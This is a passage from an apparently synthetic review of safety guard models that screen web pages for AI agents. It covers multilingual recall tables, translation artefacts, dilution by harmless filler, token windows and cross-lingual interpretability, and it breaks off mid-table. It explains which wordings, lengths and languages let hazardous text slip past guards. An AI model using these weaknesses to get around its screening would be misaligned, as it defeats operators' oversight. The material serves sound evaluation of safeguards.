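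Translated text may be easier for a guard to classify than text originally written in the language, because translation systems tend to produce clean, standard prose that keeps the structure of the English. Many guards have also learned this style from translated training examples. Translated text may instead be harder to classify because the translation can be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports such problems in low-resource languages from building its training data. One translation model produced repetitive text in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. Another answered a translation request with a refusal in Swahili, and an English keyword filter then accepted the refusal as a harmless example.

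Automatic checks of the translations can also fail. HaloGuard's developers used a model to check whether each translation kept the original meaning. In a trial on 30 harmful texts in Amharic, it rejected 29 translations that other checks, including manual review, found accurate. The developers then switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) presents the most relevant test for African languages. The test is built from English questions that experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and lawyers, wrote to probe AI systems. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Other models then wrote one conversation in which the assistant followed the rules and one in which it broke them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten African languages.

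The researchers tested eight guards with everything in English, with only the conversation translated, and with both the conversation and the rules translated:

| Guard | All in English | Conversation translated | Both translated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
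| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

If half the conversations break a rule, as the construction suggests, the formula puts Qwen3Guard's recall between 47% and 93% in English and between 18% and 36% when the conversation is in an African language. These ranges don't overlap, so the guard must have missed more violations in the African-language conversations, however its false-positive rate changed. When the rules are also translated, the range is 26% to 53%, which overlaps with the English one.

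The first five guards in the table check for fixed categories of harm, but many of the rules concern misinformation, stereotypes or the quality of advice. A guard for dangerous content may not be designed to flag a conversation that breaks one of these rules, so Qwen3Guard's scores don't estimate how often it misses hazardous text. This explains some of the low English scores, but not why the same guard does so much worse on the same kind of material in translation.

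F1 scores in the table can fall even when a model misses a smaller share of violations. According to Abdullahi and colleagues, PolyGuard and CultureGuard missed the largest share of violations in English. When everything was translated, CultureGuard missed a smaller share but its F1 still fell by 20 points, so its false alarms must have risen sharply.

The filtering of poor translations also affected some languages far more than others. The researchers kept all 435 Swahili items but only 98 of 388 in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja. They dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because nearly all its translations failed. The surviving Igbo items are those that were easiest to translate, so a guard may well classify them more accurately than ordinary Igbo text. The researchers based the filtering cut-off on the judgments of four volunteers, who each checked 20 items in one language, and applied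 it to languages that nobody had checked.

Zhao and colleagues avoided translation. They extracted safety rules from 17 laws and policy documents on AI and had models write test items directly in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. The simple queries break a rule openly. The rewritten ones have the same intent but read like professional or bureaucratic enquiries. Results for five of the guards were:

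| Guard | Recall, simple queries | Recall, rewritten queries | False positives, rewritten queries | F1, rewritten queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% | 47% | 45% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 1% | 0.06 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 2% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 4% | 0% | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 72% | 0% | 0.84 |

The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard because it accepts custom policies and so received the relevant rule with each query. The other four models had only their built-in categories, and some of the rules cover obligations of AI developers that no general guard would be built to check. Native speakers agreed with the benchmark's labels only 81.6% of the time, so some apparent misses may be due to doubtful labels.

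The simple and rewritten queries come from the same rules, so the drop in recall between them is harder to explain away. Qwen3Guard's recall fell from 44% on simple queries to 4% on rewritten ones. Formal, professional wording seems to hide harmful intent from most of these guards, which is worrying for technical pages in any language. But all 13 settings use languages with plenty of text, and the results for these five guards are pooled across settings, so the benchmark provides little evidence about low-resource languages.

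The first row is another example of F1 being misleading. Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 47% of the harmful queries and 45% of the harmless ones, which is barely better than chance. Yet its F1 is higher than that of PolyGuard-Qwen, which did distinguish harmful queries from harmless ones.

### What 50 examples can show

Shin and Hwang (2026) compared guards with human judgment in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. They wanted to make models safer in low-resource languages and measured their success with two automatic judges, Qwen3Guard and the general model Gemma 3 27B, which they gave instructions taken from Llama Guard 3.

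To check the judges, they drew 50 harmful prompts per language from MultiJail, a multilingual set of unsafe requests. GPT-5 translated the models' responses into Korean, and human annotators labelled each response safe or unsafe. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the annotators, with a 95% confidence interval calculated here for Qwen3Guard:

| Language | Qwen3Guard | 95% interval | Gemma 3 |
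| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean | 100% | 93–100% | 88% |
| Bengali | 86% | 74–93% | 80% |
| Telugu | 86% | 74–93% | 76% |
| Swahili | 70% | 56–81% | 64% |

The Swahili figure means that Qwen3Guard agreed with the annotators on 35 of 50 responses. The standard error of that proportion is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 0.065. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 57% to 83%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, is 56% to 81%.

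Qwen3Guard is therefore very likely worse in Swahili than in Korean. The difference between Swahili and Bengali is much less certain, and the gap between the two judges in Swahili is only three responses. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 320 examples, all of them hazardous if the interval is for recall.

The smallest samples in *UbuntuGuard* also give imprecise error rates. In Nyanja, which had 39 items, the average error rate was 44% when everything was translated. For a single guard, 17 errors in 39 items would give a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 59%.

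Agreement also doesn't measure recall, because Qwen3Guard's 15 disagreements in Swahili could be misses, false alarms or a mixture. Other figures in the paper suggest they are mostly misses. Across all the Swahili responses from one of the models, Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 3 classified 72.9% as unsafe and Qwen3Guard only 27.2%. On that model's Korean responses, the two judges' rates were almost identical, at 10.7% and 11.0%.

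Combining these rates with the human check gives a rough estimate of how many unsafe responses Qwen3Guard misses. If the 50 responses were typical of Qwen 3 8B, then out of every 100 responses Gemma 3 would flag 73 and misclassify 36, so at least 37 must be unsafe. Qwen3Guard would flag 27 and misclassify 30, so at most 57 can be unsafe. At either end of that range, Qwen3Guard would miss a little over half of the unsafe responses. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B, the other model in the study, gives a miss rate between 67% and 88%.

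This estimate is fragile because Shin and Hwang don't say which model wrote the 50 responses, the annotators read translations, and the sample is tiny. It is still a good reason to test this guard properly on Swahili before relying on it, especially since "70% agreement" sounds like a miss rate of 30%.

### Is coverage broad or uneven?

Guard developers argue that coverage is now broad. The Qwen Team reports that Qwen3Guard does well even on languages with little safety training data, and credits the multilingual ability of the underlying Qwen3 models. Its best evidence is that scores on PolyGuard answers vary little between languages and that the guard's strict-mode average over 30 languages on RTP-LX is 83.9, compared with 35.7 for NemoGuard. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) also claims support for 119 languages and leading scores on multilingual benchmarks. Its guard averages 87.1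 on English prompts and 87.4 on Chinese ones, but the two averages come from different mixes of tests.

Zhao and colleagues' results for BabelGuard, a guard they trained partly on their own benchmark's training set, also support this view. Across all 13 language settings, the larger version's F1 is between 0.95 and 0.99 on simple queries and between 0.62 and 0.68 on model answers. Its scores are lower on answers in every setting, but no language is much worse than the rest.

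Developers can also argue that wrong test labels inflate published miss rates. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its benchmark errors and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller guard's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. However, they judged the labels against their own safety policy and reviewed only English benchmarks. Label errors may be more common in translated tests, but correcting them may not always favour the guard.

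Critics reply that these averages come from the languages and harms that developers chose to test. Abdullahi and colleagues argue that English-centred benchmarks overestimate safety in other languages, and their results for NeMoGuard, Qwen3Guard and both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard support this. Shin and Hwang found that both judges agreed least with humans in Swahili. Guard models may also handle mixed-language text poorly. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 0.77 on MultiJail but 0.56 on a set of prompts that switch between languages.

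The developers and the critics mostly describe different languages. The flat results come from languages such as Korean, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, for which recent guards have plenty of training data, and the developers' case is fairly strong there. The evidence from African languages favours the critics, though it rests on translated conversations about policy rules and on 50 Swahili responses. Neither side has published recall on technical hazards in a low-resource language. A guard's multilingual average probably overstates its performance in Swahili or Igbo.

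## Carrying guard scores over from prompts to whole pages

Almost all the scores in the previous section are for requests, answers and short conversations, but page screening applies the same guards to whole web pages. A page doesn't show what its reader intends to do with it. It usually contains explanations rather than requests, its hazardous passages are mixed in with harmless ones, and it can be a hundred times as long as a typical test prompt. Each of these differences could lower a guard's recall, even in English.

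### One guard on requests and on pages

The most direct evidence comes from *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, for which Nawal and colleagues built a collection of real web pages called HarmURLBench. They took 320 requests from HarmBench and searched the web for pages on the subject of each. GPT-4 rated every page for relevance and scored its stance on a five-point scale, from opposing the request to directly providing what it asks for. The researchers kept only relevant pages, with at most one per request at each point of the stance scale. That left 1,405 pages, all in English. Human annotators rescored 300 pages without seeing GPT-4's ratings. The main annotator's agreement with GPT-4 on stance was good, with a weighted kappa of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

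The researchers then ran Llama Guard 3 8B on the text of each page, without any request. This test used all 1,498 pages they had collected, before the relevance filter:

| What the page does | Pages | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposes the request | 320 | 18.8% |
| Discusses the subject without providing what the request asks for | 300 | 21.0% |
| Provides part of it | 274 | 20.4% |
| Provides most of it | 289 | 27.3% |
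| Directly provides it | 315 | 39.4% |

The guard missed about 61% of the directly enabling pages. It also flagged nearly a fifth of the pages with arguments against the request, such as warnings and safety advice, which most operators would want their agent to read.

In a second test, on the 296 directly enabling pages in the final collection, the same guard flagged 53.7%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The first test included 19 more pages, but even if the guard had missed all of them, removing them would raise the first rate only to 41.9%. The two tests may have presented the pages to the guard differently, for example as a user's message in one and as an assistant's answer in the other. If so, a formatting choice that few operators would think to test can change recall by 14 percentage points.

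In the second test, the guard also classified the 296 harmful requests that go with these pages and flagged 97.3% of them. The requests and pages concern the same harms, so a difference in subject can't explain the much lower recall on pages. Based on the guard's F1 of 99.0 on HarmBench prompts, one would have expected it to miss about 2% of hazardous texts, but it missed between 46% and 61% of the pages. All the pages were in English, so the weakness exists even without a change of language.

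These figures are only a rough guide to how the guard handles technical hazards. Eighty of the 320 requests ask for copyrighted text, and only 42 concern chemical or biological harm. The guard's most common label for enabling pages was intellectual property. If about 80 of the 315 enabling pages in the first test were copyright pages, the guard flagged between 19% of the others (if it caught every copyright page) and 53% (if it caught none). Some pages that GPT-4 rated in the top group may also not materially help anyone cause serious harm, and a guard would be right to pass them.

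The guard flagged only 0.4% of 488 harmless pages paired with trivia questions, so an operator could lower its threshold somewhat to catch more hazardous pages. The extra false alarms would mostly be on pages that discuss a danger in order to prevent it, which the guard already flags far more often than ordinary pages.

### A page states no intent

A harmful prompt usually contains a request that shows what the person wants. Guard developers use this in training. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0*, for example, pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, so that the guard learns to judge by intent. A web page often gives the guard no evidence of intent, because the same account of how a poison acts can help a toxicologist or a poisoner.

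Nawal and colleagues tested how much the request matters by giving Llama Guard 3 the request and the page together. They used the 281 opposing and 296 enabling pages, first with the original harmful request and then with a neutral request for a summary of the page:

| What the guard received | Opposing pages | Enabling pages | All 577 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request alone | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
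| Page alone | 37.0% | 53.7% | 45.6% |
| Harmful request and page | 83.3% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| Neutral request and page | 27.4% | 42.2% | 35.0% |

The guard flagged 86.1% of the pairs when the request was openly harmful, but only 35.0% when the same pages came with a neutral request for a summary. The request accounts for nearly all of the 86.1%. Adding the page to a harmful request lowered the flag rate by about 11 points, and adding a neutral request to an enabling page lowered it from 53.7% to 42.2%.

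The 42.2% figure is probably more relevant to a browsing agent. A guard on the user's request will usually catch an openly harmful one, whatever language the agent's sources are in. Page screening adds most when the request shows little sign of harm, either because the user has worded it blandly or because it is an ordinary question that happens to lead the agent to a hazardous page. In those cases the guard has to judge from the page alone, and the page's language matters most.

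*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* examined a related problem, whether harmless documents distract a guard when it classifies a request. The study tested three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks. Each guard classified every request once by itself and once with five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had returned for it. The passages didn't change what the person was asking for, so the verdict should have stayed the same. On average, 10.9% of verdicts flipped, and 72% of those flips were from right to wrong. The share of harmful requests that the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with 24% of its verdicts flipping.

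A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect, and randomly chosen passages also caused it, though usually less strongly. Making the largest guard reason for longer reduced the flips only slightly. Instructions to ignore the documents also reduced them only slightly, and for four of the five guards, the instructions raised the share of flips that were for the worse.

The researchers also tested the guards on 1,569 harmless requests of the kind that guards tend to flag by mistake. About 14% of verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips were for the worse. The added passages seem to have made the guards more likely to answer "safe" in both experiments, which improves accuracy on harmless requests but reduces it on harmful ones.

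In She and colleagues' experiment, the document is background for the guard to ignore, but in page screening it is the text to classify. Their 10.9% is therefore not a miss rate for pages and can't be added to one. Still, if encyclopedic text next to a harmful request makes a guard more likely to pass the request, harmless paragraphs may well make it more likely to pass a hazardous paragraph next to them.

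### Explanatory and technical prose

Qwen3Guard's recall fell to 4% on Zhao and colleagues' rewritten queries, which suggests that guards do badly with formal, professional language, and web pages consist largely of such language. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) argue that existing moderation tools suit sentences rather than pages and confuse pages that discuss a harm with pages that promote it. They had two experts label 491 web pages, with separate categories for "topical" pages, such as news reports or medical advice about self-harm, and "toxic" pages, such as those with instructions for illegal activities.

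Mendu and colleagues first tested Perspective API, a widely used service that scores text for toxicity. They cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and used the highest score. On toxic pages, the service had a recall of 51% and a precision of 80%, close to its 55% and 82% on a separate set of short texts from OpenAI. The sets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that length was not the main problem once the pages were in pieces. They attribute the low recall to the service having learned mainly from hate, sexual content and bias, which makes it worse at detecting other harms.

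GPT-4o did better when its instructions explained the difference between discussing a harm and promoting it, with 79% recall and 87% precision. With the same instructions, recall was 55% for Gemini 2 Flash and 23% for Gemma 2 27B, so an operator can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with a cheaper one. GPT-4o had particular trouble with pages that report a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it.

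Topical pages are more common than toxic ones. In the three web corpora that Mendu and colleagues examined, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% were topical. A guard that reacts to a page's subject will therefore block many pages that an agent has good reason to read.

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three general language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to pick out hateful, offensive or toxic sentences from a numbered list. The models recognised explicit sentences, which often contain telltale words, more consistently than implicit ones, whose meaning the reader has to infer. Technical instructions resemble the implicit sentences in this respect, but this is only an analogy. None of these experiments isolates technical writing, and a guard might recognise chemical names or software terms more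 easily than veiled hatred.

### Harmless text around a hazardous passage

A hazardous page may have one paragraph that matters and forty that don't. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured what this does to guards. They took short harmful and harmless texts from 17 existing safety benchmarks and surrounded each with neutral passages from English Wikipedia, until the whole text was between 256 and 32,768 words long. They then ran 15 guards on 30,400 such texts, counting the strict and loose modes of a guard separately. The recall of some of them was:

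| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 56.5% | 44.5% | 39.3% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

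Recall fell for every guard as text got longer, but by very different amounts. At 4,096 words, the length of an ordinary long article, Llama Guard 3 had lost more than half its recall and gpt-oss-safeguard almost none. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on HarmURLBench, so their page-screening rates may be too pessimistic for an operator whose guard handles long text better. Nobody seems to have run those other guards on the same pages.

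Chen and colleagues then tested whether long texts are harder because of their length or because the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of them. In texts made only of copies of the harmful passage, average recall fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768 words. With harmless filler, it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%, which suggests that dilution has a much larger effect than length alone.

Two further experiments on six of the guards support this. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage, average recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept an equal amount of filler instead, recall dropped to 24.0%, so shortening the text alone doesn't help. They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a text contributes to a model's output. From the shortest texts to the longest, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor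 of three to five, and the guard's score for "unsafe" also fell relative to its score for "safe".

Most guards' false-positive rates didn't rise as the texts got longer. Llama Guard 3's rate fell from 7.9% at 256 words to 2.7% at 4,096 words. Its verdicts shifted towards "safe" for both harmful and harmless texts, which suggests an operator could recover some recall by using a lower threshold for long pages.

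kNNGuard, a guard of a different design, also does worse on long texts. It compares a model's internal response to a text with its responses to stored safe and unsafe examples. In the tests reported in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026), the stored examples were all short. With one underlying model, the guard's AUROC (the probability that a random harmful text gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one) was 0.777 for texts of up to 256 tokens and 0.587 for texts of over 1,000 tokens. With another model, it fell from 0.706 to 0.521, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

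Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that models generally detected harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of a text, and did best when about a quarter of the text was harmful. Web pages often open with menus, introductions and background, which would put the hazardous part later, where detection is generally less reliable.

All these texts are artificial. In *LongGuard*, the harmful passage is a benchmark prompt or answer inserted into encyclopedia text. Half the filler was on a similar subject to the passage, but real pages have headings, links between sections and a consistent style. These features could make a hazardous passage either easier or harder to notice.

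### Windows and tokens

Some guards never process the whole page. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, most guard models have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The simplest way to handle a longer text is to truncate it, keeping the beginning and discarding the rest. HaloGuard's own training examples were at most 1,200 tokens long, and most were far shorter. Its translated examples had a median length of 51 tokens and a maximum of 553.

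The limit is measured in tokens, so how much content fits depends on the language. A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of character sequences that were frequent in a sample of text. Common English words usually get one token each. If the sample contained little Amharic or Lao, the tokenizer breaks words in those languages into many short pieces, and the same content takes more tokens.

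Suppose an English page has 6,000 tokens and its translation has three times as many. A single 1,024-token window covers 17% of the English page and under 6% of the translation. The guard does not check anything after that window, however well it handles the language.

The usual remedy is a sliding window. The guard classifies the first 1,024 tokens, moves forward by a fixed stride, classifies the 1,024 tokens from there, and repeats until the end of the page. The system blocks the page if the guard labels any window unsafe. With a stride of 512 tokens, a page of L tokens needs (L − 1,024) / 512 windows, rounded up, plus one. If each window of a harmless page has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that the system blocks the page is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of windows.

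| | English page | Translation at three times the tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 6,000 tokens | 18,000 tokens |
| Share covered by one window | 17% | under 6% |
| Windows needed for full coverage | 11 | 35 |
| Chance of blocking the page if it is harmless | 10.5% | 29.7% |

Full coverage thus produces more false alarms, especially for readers of the language with longer token sequences. To lower the translation's false-alarm rate to the English page's 10.5%, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate per window from 1% to about 0.3%, which would normally mean a higher threshold and more missed hazards.

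The factor of three is assumed for this example. The true ratio depends on the language and the guard's tokenizer. An operator can measure it in minutes by running the tokenizer on a few hundred documents and their translations, and should do so for each guard because two guards may tokenize the same language very differently.

The assumption of independent errors is also too simple. Neighbouring windows share half their text, and all the windows of a page share a subject, so false alarms will tend to cluster on the same pages. The real rate for whole pages should therefore be between 1% and the figures in the table. But 1% per window may be too low. The smaller HaloGuard model has a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on English benchmarks. At that rate, under the same assumptions, the system would block 38% of harmless English pages and 79% of the translations. Many of the harmless prompts in those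 benchmarks are deliberately borderline, so ordinary pages should be blocked less often.

A higher token count also affects whether a passage fits in one window. With these settings, any passage of up to 512 tokens fits entirely inside at least one window, so the guard would classify a hazardous 400-token English passage whole. In a language that needs three times as many tokens, the same passage would take 1,200, more than any window can hold, and the guard would classify only fragments of it.

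That is a particular problem if the harm comes from combining parts of a page. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on another guard, argues that many risks appear only across a whole document and not in short extracts. A page might list materials in one section and explain what to do with them in another, with neither section looking hazardous by itself. Any-window flagging would miss such a page even if the windows covered all of it.

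Splitting a text works when the hazardous passage is recognisable by itself. Chen and colleagues divided texts into separate pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the text's length, and flagged a text if any piece was unsafe. On their test set, the average F1 of six guards rose from 64.9 to 82.0. Llama Guard 3 gained 27 points, while PolyGuard, which already did well on long text, gained only 2. The extra false alarms didn't cancel out the benefit in that test, but they would matter more on the open web, where hazardous texts are rarer.

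Reading more of a page may also raise recall only slightly. Mendu and colleagues trained two versions of a classifier on whole web pages, one taking up to 512 tokens and the other up to 1,024. Doubling the window raised recall on toxic pages only from 79% to 81%. Hateful or pornographic pages are probably much the same from top to bottom, so a guard can recognise them from the opening. Truncation would reduce recall far more on technical pages that become hazardous halfway through.

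Finally, 35 windows require 35 runs of the guard, and the agent has to wait for them. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends the sliding window mainly for monitoring that runs alongside the system or afterwards. That is too late for page screening, because the reader model will already have processed the page. An operator can shorten the wait by running the windows in parallel, but this needs more hardware.

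### From English pages to pages in other languages

No one appears to have published a measurement of a guard's recall on hazardous pages in any language but English, whether the pages are translated or original. Published results cover either prompts and answers in many languages or pages in English. Anyone who wants a figure for Swahili pages has to combine these two kinds of results.

A variation in *LongGuard* comes closest to a multilingual test of pages. Chen and colleagues replaced the English filler with text from Chinese Wikipedia, and the average recall of six guards fell from 71.7% at 256 words to 38.7% at 32,768, so dilution also occurs with Chinese filler. But the harmful passages came from the same pool as before, so the experiment did not test whether guards recognise hazardous passages in Chinese.

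Combining the two kinds of result requires a guess about how the losses in recall interact. In an invented example, a guard flags 95% of harmful English prompts, 50% of hazardous English pages and 60% of harmful Swahili prompts. If moving from prompts to pages reduces recall by the same proportion in both languages, the guard will flag 0.60 × 50/95, or about 32%, of hazardous Swahili pages. If the texts that are hard in Swahili are largely the ones that are hard as pages, the losses overlap and the figure could be close to 50%. If each difficulty makes the other worse, the figure will be below 32%.

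There is some reason to fear the last case. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that guards' multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translations of English safety data. If these translations are as short as HaloGuard's, a long page originally written in Swahili differs from the guard's training data in both length and style. But a hazardous page might be easier to classify than a prompt in the same language, because technical pages often keep chemical formulas, product names or code in Latin script, and a guard may recognise those without understanding the sentences around them.

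Translating a page into a language that needs more tokens makes it longer but leaves the hazardous share of it roughly unchanged. For a guard that processes the whole page, dilution should therefore be about as bad as in English, and only the smaller effect of length would grow with the number of tokens. For a guard with a short window, extra tokens reduce coverage or require more windows. A long-context guard is probably the safer choice for languages that need many tokens, provided it can handle those languages, but this too is an inference from English results.

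Much of the material for a direct test already exists. For their later study of how language affects agents' tool calls and answers, Nawal and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate 296 directly enabling HarmURLBench pages into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili. Two other models each rated at least 97.3% of the page translations as preserving the meaning and the actionable content. Running a guard on these pages would measure its recall in each language to within about six percentage points, and comparing the results with those for the English originals would show how much of the loss is due to language. The test would also need translations of harmless pages to compare false-positive rates. Pages originally written in these languages would need a separate test.

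## Whether the model understands a page its guard misreads

A hazardous Swahili page that gets past the guard does no harm through the agent if the reader model can't understand Swahili. The guard and the reader are both language models, and both do worse in languages with little training text, so they might fail on the same pages. How much this overlap protects an operator depends on how models transfer meaning between languages and how much better the reader does this than the guard.

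### How a model reads in one language and answers in another

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers can break these numbers down into features, patterns that become active when the text concerns a particular thing, such as smallness or Texas. Many features respond to the same meaning in several languages, which makes internal translation possible.

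In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that are shared between languages. When researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active each time and activated features for largeness. Features specific to the language of the question then led the model to answer in that language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

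Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, measured where in a model the shared features are. They trained small models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and gave each feature a multilingual score:

score = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, average scores were low in the first layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the end. The early layers mostly assemble the words of a particular language, the middle layers work with meanings shared across languages, and the last layers produce words in the output language. A four-layer model did not show this rise and fall in scores.

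When an agent reads a Swahili page to answer an English request, the model's early layers combine Swahili tokens into words, and its middle layers represent their meaning partly with features that English text also activates. As the model writes each English word, attention brings in information from the page. The model doesn't need to write out a translation, so a guard may have no English version to check until the answer appears.

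Models that reason in writing before they answer may be an exception. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that several models almost always wrote their reasoning in English, even when they answered in another language.

This account of the mechanism is based on short prompts in languages with plenty of available text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that its method, which studies a simplified copy of the model, gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. There is good evidence that internal translation happens, but it doesn't show how reliably it works on a long technical page in Swahili.

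### Do models "think in English"?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) examined Llama 2 with the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When Llama 2 translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the first half of the layers gave no sensible word. Later layers gave the English "flower", and only the last ones gave the Chinese word.

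In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) saw the same pattern for words that carry much of a sentence's meaning in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They also steered models by adding a vector to their activations. This worked better when they computed the vector from English text than from text in the language the model was reading and writing. They conclude that models make key decisions in a representation closest to English.

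The rival view is that the shared concepts are not tied to any language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) averaged a concept's internal representation over several languages and inserted the average into Llama 2 7B, and the model could still translate the concept. On this view, the logit lens may show English words because they are the nearest match in a vocabulary that the model learned mostly from English.

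Training data also matters. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found that models with extra Japanese training produced both Japanese and English words in their middle layers, and favoured whichever language was closer to the output language. Harrasse and colleagues trained one model on no English, and its multilingual scores rose and fell through the layers in the same way. Shared middle layers therefore don't depend on English, though a model trained mostly on English may still favour it. *LinguaMap* (2026) interprets Anthropic's results as further evidence that English is often the default.

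For page screening, it matters more whether text in a given language activates the shared features at all. Harrasse and colleagues traced failures outside English to several causes. Their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, so the first layers had to use their capacity to reassemble them. The groups of shared features in the middle layers were weaker, as were the late features that produce words in the output language. Weak late features mainly affect writing, so an agent that reads Swahili and answers in English may largely avoid that problem.

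A model's ability to understand a language in one script may not carry over to another. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites research in which writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual non-Latin script activated a largely different set of features in the model.

### Why the guard can lag behind the reader

Shared features also let a guard work in languages for which it has no safety labels. If a Swahili page and an English page about the same poison activate the same features, what the guard learned from English examples also applies to the Swahili page. *CREST* (2025) relied on this transfer. It trained a small guard, intended for 100 languages, on safety data machine-translated into 13 well-resourced ones.

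Such transfer fails in languages that the guard's own shared features cover poorly, and the reader's may cover more. The reader is usually much larger, since a guard has to be cheap enough to run on every page. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) gives scores for guards of different sizes on 100 plainly harmful requests. The test has no harmless requests, so its F1 scores convert exactly to recall:

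| Guard | English recall | Bengali recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98% | 91% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 52% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 83% | 74% |

The two versions of Llama Guard perform equally well in English, so an operator who tested only in English would see no reason to pay for the larger one. The test can't show whether either version also flags more harmless Bengali text.

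Knowledge of Swahili depends on model size in a similar way. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the knowledge of a language that a teacher of early reading needs. The strongest models scored above 90% in both English and Swahili. The two best models under 10 billion parameters scored 91.7% and 73.0% in English but 51.9% and 40.7% in Swahili. These scores don't directly measure how well a model understands a Swahili page, but they are relevant because most guards are also under 10 billion parameters.

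Unlike the reader, the guard also needs labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. These exist mainly in English or, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes, in machine translations from it. A reader can learn Swahili from any Swahili text, such as news, encyclopedia articles or religious writing. More Swahili text on the web improves a guard only when its developer rebuilds it on a newer base model, and even then the new text adds no safety labels.

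### The comprehension probe

In October 2026, Nawal and colleagues tested how well ten models understand harmful requests in seven languages, as part of their study of language effects in agents. They gave each model a translated request without tools or a web page. The model had to summarize the request in one English sentence, without fulfilling it, and label the request harmful or safe. GPT-4o then compared the summary with the original English request and accepted the summary if the task, its object and the topic were the same.

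The table shows the share of requests whose goal the models recovered, for the three groups in the study and for two individual models:

| Request language | 3–14 billion parameters (4 models) | 27–31 billion (2 models) | Closed models (4) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
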